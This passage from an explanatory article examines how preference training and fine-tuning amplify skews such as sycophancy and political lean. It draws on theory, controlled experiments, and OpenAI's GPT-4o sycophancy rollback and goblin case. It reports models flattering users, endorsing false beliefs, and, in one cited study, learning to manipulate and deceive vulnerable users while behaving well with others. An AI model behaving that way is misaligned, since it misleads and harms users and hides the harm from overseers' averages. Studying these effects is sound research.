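The same closed-form solution can predict what happens to any behaviour, including undesirable ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply it to answers that endorse a user's false belief. Let b(y) be 1 if an answer does this and 0 if it doesn't. They prove that

change in the rate of the behaviour = Cov(b, e^(r/β)) / Z

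where the covariance is over the reference model's answers. Z is always positive, so RLHF makes the behaviour more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward. If the correlation is negative, RLHF makes it less common. The theorem assumes nothing about sycophancy in particular and would apply equally to recommending home ownership or using lists.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

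change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the behaviour's rate in the reference model, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(r/β) for answers with and without it. In the running example, p = 0.5 and m₁ is 1.5 times m₀ at β = 1. Setting m₀ to 1 makes Z = 1.25, so the change is 0.25 × 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.10, which takes X from 50% to 60% as before.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when the reference model almost never or almost always shows the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a reference model that is confident in the facts, whatever the user believes, is protected against amplification. This protection depends on optimisation being weak. With the same reward gap of 0.41, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers rises to 1.5% at β = 1, but to 37% at β = 0.1.

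When optimisation is weak, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. With strong optimisation, a few very high scores can reverse this. Suppose a model agrees with the user half the time and every agreeing answer scores 1. Of the correcting answers, 95% score 0 and 5% score 3, for an average of 0.15. At β = 1, RLHF raises the rate of agreement from 50% to 58%. At β = 0.5, where optimisation is stronger, it lowers the rate to 26%, because the few corrections that score 3 now receive most of the probability. Similarly, a reward that favours honesty on average may still increase flattery if a few flattering answers score extremely well.

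Shapira and colleagues also trace the average reward back to the labels, using only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each pair, they take the log-odds that labellers choose the agreeing answer, then average these over the pairs. If labellers' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when this average is positive.

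Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than the answers they are compared with. If they win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 2% of the time in the tenth, they win 54% overall, but their average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, which makes their average reward lower.

Labellers might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason is common, labellers should favour sycophantic answers more when they wrote the prompt themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

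### Testing the prediction on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions to which an earlier project had added pressure from the user. For example, a question about whether muscle can turn into fat was followed by "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers supporting the user's view and 64 correcting it. They then scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with sizes from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

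The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better in this respect.

Next, the researchers applied best-of-N selection to answers from a separate SFT model. The theory makes a similar prediction for this method, except that an answer's weight depends on its rank among the reference model's answers rather than on the exponential of its score. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

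That result supports the central claim that optimisation can push the same behaviour in either direction. It also means that the reward favoured correcting the user on most of these prompts. The SFT model became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning. This fits the theory less directly, because whether the overall rate of sycophancy rises or falls depends on how large the changes are on each kind of prompt.

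The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of change. The two instructions may have produced different styles as well as different verdicts, and reward models might prefer an encouraging tone to a corrective one regardless of content. The experiment did not control for length or emotional tone. A few prompts also had no factual answer, such as one in which the user suggests that the model's favourite colour is blue.

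### How real training departs from the ideal

All of these formulas assume that the reward model has unlimited comparisons and that training reaches the exact optimum. Real training does neither.

Developers often stop training early, which leaves the model somewhere between the reference and the optimum. In the example with an evenly split reference and β = 0.1, a model stopped halfway in log-odds would give X 88% of the time, compared with 98% at the optimum. Early stopping can't fix the mismatch that Xiao and colleagues describe, because it doesn't change the optimum. If the reference model already gives X 60% of the time, every step towards the optimum moves the model further above the share in the labels.

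Limited data can create a skew where none existed. If 100 labellers drawn from an evenly divided population compare X and Y, a 55 to 45 split could easily occur by chance. A reward model fitted to those labels alone would give X a reward 0.20 higher than Y's. Starting from an evenly split reference model, training at β = 0.1 would then produce a model that gives X 88% of the time. A real reward model learns from many prompts at once, which averages out some of these chance errors. But strong optimisation magnifies whatever error remains, whether from a biased pool or from chance.

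As training moves the language model away from the reference, the model may also find answers that score well only because the reward model misjudges unfamiliar text. Rewarding those answers can amplify traits that nobody preferred. The theorem still gives the right direction if r is the reward the model actually receives, but the labels no longer predict that reward.

The result that SFT copies a skew is also idealised, because it assumes that the model fits the proportions of X and Y exactly. A real model is trained on a limited number of examples, often several times each, and has to generalise from them to new prompts. Some experiments have found that SFT amplifies the opinions in its data too.

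## In controlled experiments, which method passes on more of a dataset's opinions?

The formulas predict that SFT copies the mixture of opinions in its data, while preference optimisation can exaggerate or shrink it. Testing this requires a dataset whose mixture is known. For *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built such datasets from survey questions and used them to train the same models in five ways.

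### Survey questions with a known mixture of opinions

The questions came from OpinionQA, which contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys run in the United States between 2017 and 2021, and records how 60 demographic groups answered. Liu and colleagues compared two groups at a time: Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no education beyond high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

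Before training, a language model helped turn every question into 25 reworded versions. The researchers trained on half of each set and held out the other half to test whether a lean carries over to new questions. They varied the mixture from 0% to 100% Democratic in steps of 10. At 60% Democratic, for example, 60% of the training examples favoured the most common Democratic answer and 40% the most common Republican one. In SFT, the model was trained to imitate the favoured answer. In DPO, every example contained both answers, and the mixture set how often the Democratic one was the chosen answer.

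The third method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes several answers to a prompt, in this case eight, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − average of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

For each prompt, the researchers drew one target answer at random, according to the mixture, and rewarded the model's answers that matched it, without using a reward model. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose six of the eight answers are Democratic and two are Republican. If the target is Democratic, the six get an advantage of about 0.6 and the two get about −1.7. If the target is Republican, the signs swap. If all eight answers agree, they get the same reward and the model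 learns nothing from that prompt.

The models were the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Every training path began with SFT, because the pretrained models could not answer in the required format and picked the first option almost every time. Some paths stopped there, and others added DPO, GRPO or both. Only the final stage of each path used skewed data, and any earlier stages used an even mixture.

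To score a model, the researchers took the answers that matched either group's most common answer and calculated the share that matched the first group's. The amplification score is how much further this share lies from 50% than the mixture does. Over the eight uneven mixtures from 10% to 90%, a model that always split its answers evenly between the groups would average −25 points, one that matched the mixture would average 0, and one that always gave the larger group's answer would average +25. The table averages the published scores over the three models and three pairs of groups.

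| Training path | Questions covered in training | Lowest and highest of the nine scores | Questions left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | +13.2 to +17.3 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | +13.6 to +18.0 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | +1.1 to +15.2 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | +0.2 to +8.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −5.7 to +17.6 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, every training path amplified the majority opinion on average. SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO amplified it by similar amounts, though adding DPO amplified it more in six of the nine combinations of model and groups. The paths that ended in GRPO amplified it least. The only negative score came from Qwen3 on education, after GRPO and then DPO.

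The mixture closest to the rent-or-buy example gave similar results. When Llama's final stage used data that were 60% Democratic, its answers sided with Democrats 72% of the time after SFT alone, 75% after SFT and DPO, and 70% after SFT and GRPO. With GRPO and then DPO, the figure was 77%.

On questions left out of training, the lean carried over but was usually weaker than in the data. SFT passed on slightly more of it than the other training paths. The lean carried over least for education, where Qwen3 scored −21.9 after SFT and GRPO, close to the score of a model that had learned no general lean.

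### Why did SFT amplify a mixture that it should copy?

How the researchers read the models' answers probably explains much of the result. They always took the option with the highest probability, so a model that copied a 60% split on every question would score 100%.

If the researchers randomly assigned the answers to the 25 versions of each question, the share of Democratic answers would vary from question to question. At a 60% mixture, Democratic answers would be in the majority for about 85% of the questions, so a model that copied the majority answer to every question would score about 85%, not 100%. The SFT model scored 72%.

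The models' probabilities suggest a larger difference between SFT and DPO than the amplification scores do. Liu and colleagues calculated a confidence measure that is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain. With an even mixture, it was below 0.25 after SFT alone and about 0.7 after SFT and DPO. If a developer sampled answers from these probabilities, the SFT model would often give either side's answer to a given question, while the DPO model would usually give the same side's answer each time. This fits the theoretical result that DPO with a small β (0.1 in this experiment) turns a slight preference into near-certainty.

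The researchers repeated the analysis with full answer probabilities. The amplification scores fell on all five paths, most for SFT, but amplification remained. They conclude that taking the most likely answer did not cause it. This conclusion is too strong, because the probability-based measure compares the model with the groups' real answers, which are often much less divided than the training data. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose the first of two options, but 60% of the training answers do. An SFT model that copies this data exactly gives that option a probability of 0.6, which is further from the Republicans' 45% than the Democrats' 55% is. The measure would therefore score the model as 100% Democratic.

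The dataset in this example also exaggerated the groups' views before any training, because it included only the most common answer. This turned a 55% majority into unanimity, much as majority voting among labellers does.

GRPO's low scores probably came from weak learning rather than a special ability to copy the mixture. The researchers had set the KL coefficient to zero, so a model that always gave the majority answer would earn the highest average reward, and GRPO should have produced the most extreme models if training had reached its optimum. Training probably stopped well short of that because there is little left to learn from once the eight answers to a prompt mostly agree. Liu and colleagues offer this explanation for the path that ran GRPO after DPO, since DPO had already made the model very confident.

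Amplification also largely disappeared when the models wrote out some reasoning before answering, and agreement rose roughly in step with the mixture. For SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 had written the reasoning in the training examples, with instructions to support whichever answer each example called for. The experiment does not establish why amplification declined.

More seriously, the models may not have learned opinions at all. When the researchers listed the same options in reverse order, the effect of the mixture usually reversed too, so a model trained on more Democratic answers became more Republican. It had apparently learned which option numbers to pick as well as, or instead of, what the options meant. Replacing the numbers with letters weakened the effect modestly for SFT but heavily for the paths that included DPO or GRPO. SFT may therefore have taught more of the opinions themselves,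 although ordinary instruction-tuned models are also sensitive to the order of options.

The main result was otherwise fairly stable. It held across three random seeds on the party questions, when SFT included five times as many general-knowledge examples as opinion examples, and when training started from models already tuned to follow instructions. None of these checks removes the dependence on option numbers, which people's answers about renting or buying would not contain.

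### Removing a lean that the model already has

Liu and colleagues next tested how easily further training could undo a model's political lean. They used SFT to create 11 versions of Llama whose answers ranged from 0% to 99% Democratic, then trained each one again with different mixtures of training data.

A second round of SFT brought the model to an even balance from every starting point when between 40% and 60% of the new examples were Democratic. DPO on evenly mixed data left the models close to where they had started. To balance a strongly Republican model, DPO needed data with a clear Democratic majority.

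The difference follows from the two objectives. When comparisons split evenly, the reward gap between the answers is zero, so the optimum under DPO is the reference model, whichever way it leans. SFT has no reference model, so its optimum depends only on the new examples. If a first round of training has made a model recommend buying in 90% of its answers, DPO on evenly divided comparisons should leave that rate unchanged, while SFT on evenly divided example answers should push it toward 50%.

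The learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, may also explain some of the contrast. It was 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO and GRPO. Such differences are common in practice, but they make it hard to tell how much of SFT's greater ability to overwrite a model's lean comes from its loss function.

Some models could not reach an even balance with any final mixture. After DPO and then GRPO, this was true of four of the 11 Llama models, five of the Qwen3 models and eight of the OLMo models. After GRPO and then DPO, the numbers were three, seven and none, respectively. DPO followed by GRPO had the lowest amplification score, but it also preserved an earlier lean most strongly. If a model always gives the Republican answer, all eight answers that GRPO samples from it will be Republican, leaving no Democratic answer to reward.

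Early training can also affect how firmly a model holds its lean, and a final opinion score doesn't fully capture this effect. In one test, the researchers told Llama to ignore the survey question and output the number of the opposing group's answer. Models that were balanced after the first stage and became Democratic in the second switched answers on 39% of the relevant questions, compared with 14% for models that had been Democratic since the first stage.

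The lean even passed to other models through data unrelated to opinions. The researchers had pairs of Llama models with opposite leans answer questions on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller models on those answers. On the covered opinion questions, the pairs of smaller models ended up between 1.5 and 5.6 points apart on average, compared with 63 points for the larger models. The transfer is small, but it is relevant to SFT because other models now write most SFT examples.

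### Opinions in open-ended answers

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, avoided the problem with option numbers by asking models to write full answers. They took 550 questions from PRISM on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had each model answer every question five times. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

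They first used SFT to train four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on one of two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and a chatbot, while Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote. In the smallest Llama model, WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised neutrality by only 1 point and support for immigration by 15.

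These shifts resemble the stances in the datasets. Among the examples that touched on the test topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% declined to take up the question and 38% gave a balanced answer. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the refusals to GPT-3.5, which wrote the dataset's replies. People usually use WildChat to teach a model to follow instructions, but SFT on it also passed on one company's decisions about how its chatbot should handle controversy.

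The researchers then applied preference optimisation to the SFT models, using Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and UltraFeedback, a large set of rated model answers. They compared DPO with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and trained separate reward models for PPO. They also tested SimPO, a method similar to DPO that has no reference model and uses a fixed target margin between the chosen and rejected answers.

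They conclude that these common datasets change a model's values little or not at all. They attribute this to the chosen and rejected answers, which mostly express similar positions and differ in style or length. To test this explanation, they had a large Qwen model write two opposing answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one for a given value and one against it. They trained some models with the supportive answer marked as chosen and others with the opposing answer marked as chosen. The table gives changes in percentage points. The synthetic results are for the smallest Llama model after SFT on WildChat, and the UltraFeedback results appear to be for the same model.

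| Preference data | Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (change in support) | Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| | Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| | Climate action | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| Synthetic, support chosen (change in support) | Abortion | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| | Immigration | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| | Climate action | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Synthetic, opposition chosen (change in opposition) | Abortion | +1 | +90 | 0 |
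| | Immigration | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| | Climate action | +4 | +57 | +2 |

The DPO results strongly support the explanation. With ordinary data, DPO barely changed support for any of the three topics, though it made answers 10 to 13 points less neutral. With opposing answers, it overrode the neutral stance the model learned from WildChat. The same algorithm can therefore preserve or replace the opinions from SFT, depending on the comparisons used in training.

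The results for the other two algorithms, PPO and SimPO, don't fit as well. UltraFeedback raised support for climate action by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO. These effects are hard to call minimal when Alpaca's 15-point effect on immigration counts as evidence of SFT's influence. Both algorithms also moved support on immigration and climate more with UltraFeedback than with the synthetic data, even though the synthetic pairs contrast much more sharply. This may be because UltraFeedback has more than six times as many pairs, which allowed many more updates.

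Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect on the synthetic data to its KL penalty, and they confirmed that a weaker penalty allows larger changes. However, DPO's learning rate was 20 times PPO's. SimPO, which has no KL penalty, used the same low rate as PPO and also changed the model less than DPO did. The experiment therefore can't show that reinforcement learning preserves a model's existing opinions better than DPO when both are equally free to change the model.

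PPO moved opinions much further in models that had started from Alpaca. When the chosen answers opposed immigration, opposition rose by 37 points under PPO and 26 under DPO. For abortion, the increases were 35 points under PPO and 68 under DPO. The published changes are identical for Llama and Qwen3 in this part of the experiment, so one set may have been copied by mistake. If the figures are right for either model, PPO does not always preserve what a model learned in SFT.

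The tests of β for DPO also conflict with the theory. Bhatia and colleagues report that smaller values of β kept the model closer to its reference, but in theory a smaller β lets a model trained to the optimum move further away. Incomplete training could explain this, because β affects how quickly a DPO model changes as well as where it should end up.

### Social bias before and after DPO

Opinion questions have recognisable sides, so researchers can build those sides into training data. But prejudice may appear only in how a model continues a sentence, and few preference datasets contain comparisons designed to change it.

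*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 public models for bias against transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people. The 16 were four versions of each of four pretrained models: the original, one with SFT alone, one with DPO alone, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The preference data, which included Anthropic's, were meant to make models helpful and harmless.

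Each prompt introduced a person and their gender identity, such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and the model continued the text. A classifier judged whether the continuation showed negative regard for the person. The table gives the percentage of negative continuations for gender-diverse identities minus the percentage for men and women.

| Pretrained model | Original | SFT | DPO only | SFT, then DPO |
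|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

For the two Llama models, SFT widened the gap considerably, and DPO then preserved or increased it. The smallest Pythia model had a large gap from the start, and neither SFT nor SFT followed by DPO changed it. In all four cases, the gap was smaller when DPO started from the pretrained model than from the SFT model. This supports the view that the reference model strongly affects the result.

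However, DPO without SFT did not reliably reduce bias. The gap clearly fell for the two Pythia models but more than doubled for Llama 13B. For Llama 7B, the paper reports the fall from 7.0 to 6.8 as significant, although their confidence intervals almost completely overlap.

"Negative regard" also covers more than hostility. In one example, a trained model continued a story about a bigender person by describing a fear of being fired if the boss found out. The classifier rated this as very likely negative, but a reader might see it as a sympathetic account of discrimination. Ovalle and colleagues found that stories of hardship and social rejection were common among the continuations that became much more negative after DPO. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a narrow, tragic way of writing about gender-diverse people rather than contempt for them.

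In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Bafghi and colleagues (2025) looked for bias that a model does not state openly. They gave Llama 3 8B tweets in African American Language and the same tweets in standard English, each followed by words such as "He is". They then compared the probabilities the model gave to personality traits and occupations. A difference between the two versions suggests that the model associates a trait or job with speakers of one dialect, even though no prompt mentions race.

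DPO and two other preference methods left the broad pattern of these associations almost unchanged. The model linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits to African American Language, and more neutral ones to standard English. The associations changed more easily when the prompts named a racial group. So a model may learn to avoid openly prejudiced statements while its associations with dialect stay much the same.

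The researchers also compared DPO with and without a preceding round of SFT on 100,000 examples, and concluded that SFT makes a model's biases harder to change later. After SFT, the changes from DPO were much more uniform across traits and jobs, with a spread 6 to 46 times smaller. But the average change was larger after SFT on two of the six measures. The test also measured only what changed during DPO, so it doesn't show whether SFT itself had increased or reduced the bias.

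Another explanation is that a pretrained model has to learn the format of a chatbot conversation during DPO, which could disturb many word probabilities. After SFT, the model has already learned the format, so DPO has less to change. The associations would then look more stable even if the model had no special tendency to keep earlier biases. Barnhart and colleagues also trained models on preference data converted into African American Language. The associations shifted somewhat towards that dialect, but the overall pattern persisted.

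### When does each method have more influence?

These experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Liu and colleagues' data, every comparison set one group's opinion against the other's, and DPO affected answers to the questions the data covered about as much as SFT did. Few comparisons in the common preference datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used had such a contrast, and DPO had little effect on the model's support or opposition. When they used synthetic comparisons that had the contrast, DPO did change the model's stance.

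Suppose a developer collects 10,000 comparisons of answers about housing, but only 500 compare a case for buying with a case for renting. Labellers favour buying in 60% of the 500. In the other 9,500, both answers recommend the same thing, so the labels affect only style and quality. The 500 comparisons still imply a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of buying, and a fully optimised model would show the same skew as if all 10,000 had compared buying with renting. In practice, models are rarely fully optimised, and relatively few training updates push the model towards buying.

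In SFT, every example that recommends buying makes similar recommendations more likely, even without a contrasting example and even if the developer included it only to teach clear writing. This is probably why SFT has the larger influence in many ordinary pipelines, where neither dataset is meant to teach opinions.

In the survey experiment, both methods exaggerated the majority view on questions that appeared in training and produced a weaker lean toward it on new ones. The tests of dialect and gender identity have even less in common with most preference data, so associations from pretraining or SFT are more likely to survive there.

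No experiment here covered every step of the rent-or-buy example, from a human labelling pool with a known skew, through a reward model, to a language model trained with reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues controlled the mixture but calculated rewards directly from survey answers. Bhatia and colleagues trained reward models for PPO, but either did not know how the labellers' opinions differed from the public's or built the preferences themselves. The evidence that DPO can pass on a skew is therefore stronger than the evidence that RLHF with a human-trained reward model can.

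The order of training also affects which remedy will work. If the example answers lean towards buying, evenly divided comparisons in a later DPO stage will mostly fail to remove that lean. A developer can correct the examples and repeat SFT, or collect comparisons that favour renting strongly enough to offset the lean. With the second option, the developer deliberately makes the comparisons favour buying less than the population's 45%, so that the final model comes closer to that figure.

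## How has biased feedback shown up in deployed models?

Sycophancy is the best-studied effect of biased feedback in deployed models, and researchers have looked for its origins in public preference data. OpenAI has also published accounts of two cases in which its rewards encouraged an unwanted habit, flattery in one and frequent mentions of goblins in the other.

### Do preference data reward agreement?

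Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a regression to the labellers' choices:

P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

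Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is that feature's weight, estimated from the choices. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a score that adds up the weighted features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices left out of the fitting, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimisation can amplify an effect of that size. A 56% win rate implies a reward gap of ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. If two answers were equally likely beforehand and differed only in whether they agreed with the user, full optimisation at β = 0.1 would make the model agree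 92% of the time.

The same researchers tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, which was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they compared its scores for an answer that agreed with the user and one that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the bare corrections explained nothing, while each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

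Human labellers also preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. They were not the users who held the mistaken belief, and they could not look anything up, so their errors suggest that they failed to spot a falsehood, not that they enjoyed being agreed with.

Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N selection made the model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers, while reinforcement learning made it more likely to praise writing that users said they liked. This fits Shapira and colleagues' theorem that optimisation can either increase or reduce sycophancy.

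A later study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), separates agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. A language model graded how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. The answers came from Anthropic's data, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers from two models. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

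| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore a preference for agreeing with true claims. Chatbot Arena is the worrying exception, since its voters favoured agreement most when the user's moral claim was wrong. They were judging answers in their own conversations, which may make agreement more attractive, but differences in the datasets' prompts and instructions could also explain the result.

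If most of the users' claims in a dataset are valid, agreeing with them is usually right, but a reward model that can't reliably detect errors may learn to reward agreement in general, just as it can learn to reward lists. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these preferences, so they can't say how much of the signal a model would learn.

For personal advice, the preference is partly about tone. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for advice in three datasets and found that the preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

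### How sycophantic are current models?

Some of the failures that Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 have largely disappeared. At the time, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They class the tendency to abandon correct answers under challenge as expired, meaning no more than a fifth of the original effect remains. The tendency to praise whatever the user likes, however, has grown stronger.

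Sycophancy also varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, 3,298 messages written to invite undeserved agreement. The rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate for every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 for GPT-4o Mini. A deployed model's sycophancy therefore depends on what the developer puts in its context as well as on its training.

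According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. Training a model on such ratings from users would reward sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

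OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

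OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes that included fresher data and a different use of memory. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have contributed to the sycophancy. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift.

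A small change in the weights given to reward signals can reverse a model's behaviour. If the primary signal scores an agreeing answer 0.5 below a correcting one, and users' clicks score it 1 point above, then weights of 0.8 and 0.2 make the agreeing answer's total reward 0.2 lower, while weights of 0.6 and 0.4 make it 0.1 higher. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, optimisation at β = 0.1 would produce 12% agreeing answers in the first case and 73% in the second. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's account gives no weights. The account also doesn't describe a test that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the clicks mattered.

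OpenAI's checks before release missed the sycophancy. Offline test results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small share of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but managers overruled them when the trial showed that users kept coming back.

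The user trial was a poor check on this bias. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so a model trained to earn approval was likely to do well in them. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. For example, someone can enjoy praise for a business plan immediately but may not learn for months that the plan was bad.

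A controlled experiment supports the idea that user feedback can produce this kind of behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models with reinforcement learning on clicks from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who responded well to these tactics. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else, so an average over all users could easily miss the problem. The experiment doesn't establish that GPT-4o learned anything similar, and vulnerable users may be harder to identify in real life than in a simulation.

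*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less when researchers tested both through the chat interface, though harmful behaviour remained substantial.

### Why did OpenAI's models keep mentioning goblins?

The second case is a harmless habit, overuse of the word "goblin", which is easier to trace because the word is simple to count. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated in one optional personality, "Nerdy". That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

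The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explains some of the difference. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with these words. OpenAI didn't report how much higher the scores were.

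Training applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Yet as mentions of goblins rose with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. For example, a rise from one in 100 answers to two in 100 with the instructions would have come with a rise from one in 10,000 to about two in 10,000 without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from one setting to the other. The same network produces the answers in both settings, so training that makes a word more likely in one can easily make it more likely in the other.

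OpenAI designed the goblin reward, and its account does not trace the preference for creatures to labellers. The case is therefore good evidence that a skewed reward can change a deployed model, but not of how a labelling pool skews a reward. It also suggests that comparing the scores of answers with and without "delve" would help settle the argument over that word. OpenAI could make such a comparison, whereas outside researchers had to guess at the reward from people's choices between abstracts.

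Designed rewards can encourage more serious habits, such as sycophancy, in the same way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring guidelines for 20 desirable qualities, without mentioning sycophancy. The guideline for supportiveness still rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers trained a small Llama model with GRPO, using an AI judge that followed either one of these guidelines or one that rewarded the opposite quality. Undeserved agreement averaged 39.9% with the original guidelines and 36.9% with the opposite ones, and it was higher with the original guideline for all 20 qualities. However, the researchers had chosen qualities likely to have this effect. When they tested 20 qualities chosen at random, agreement rose for some and fell for others.

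### When RLHF outputs become SFT data

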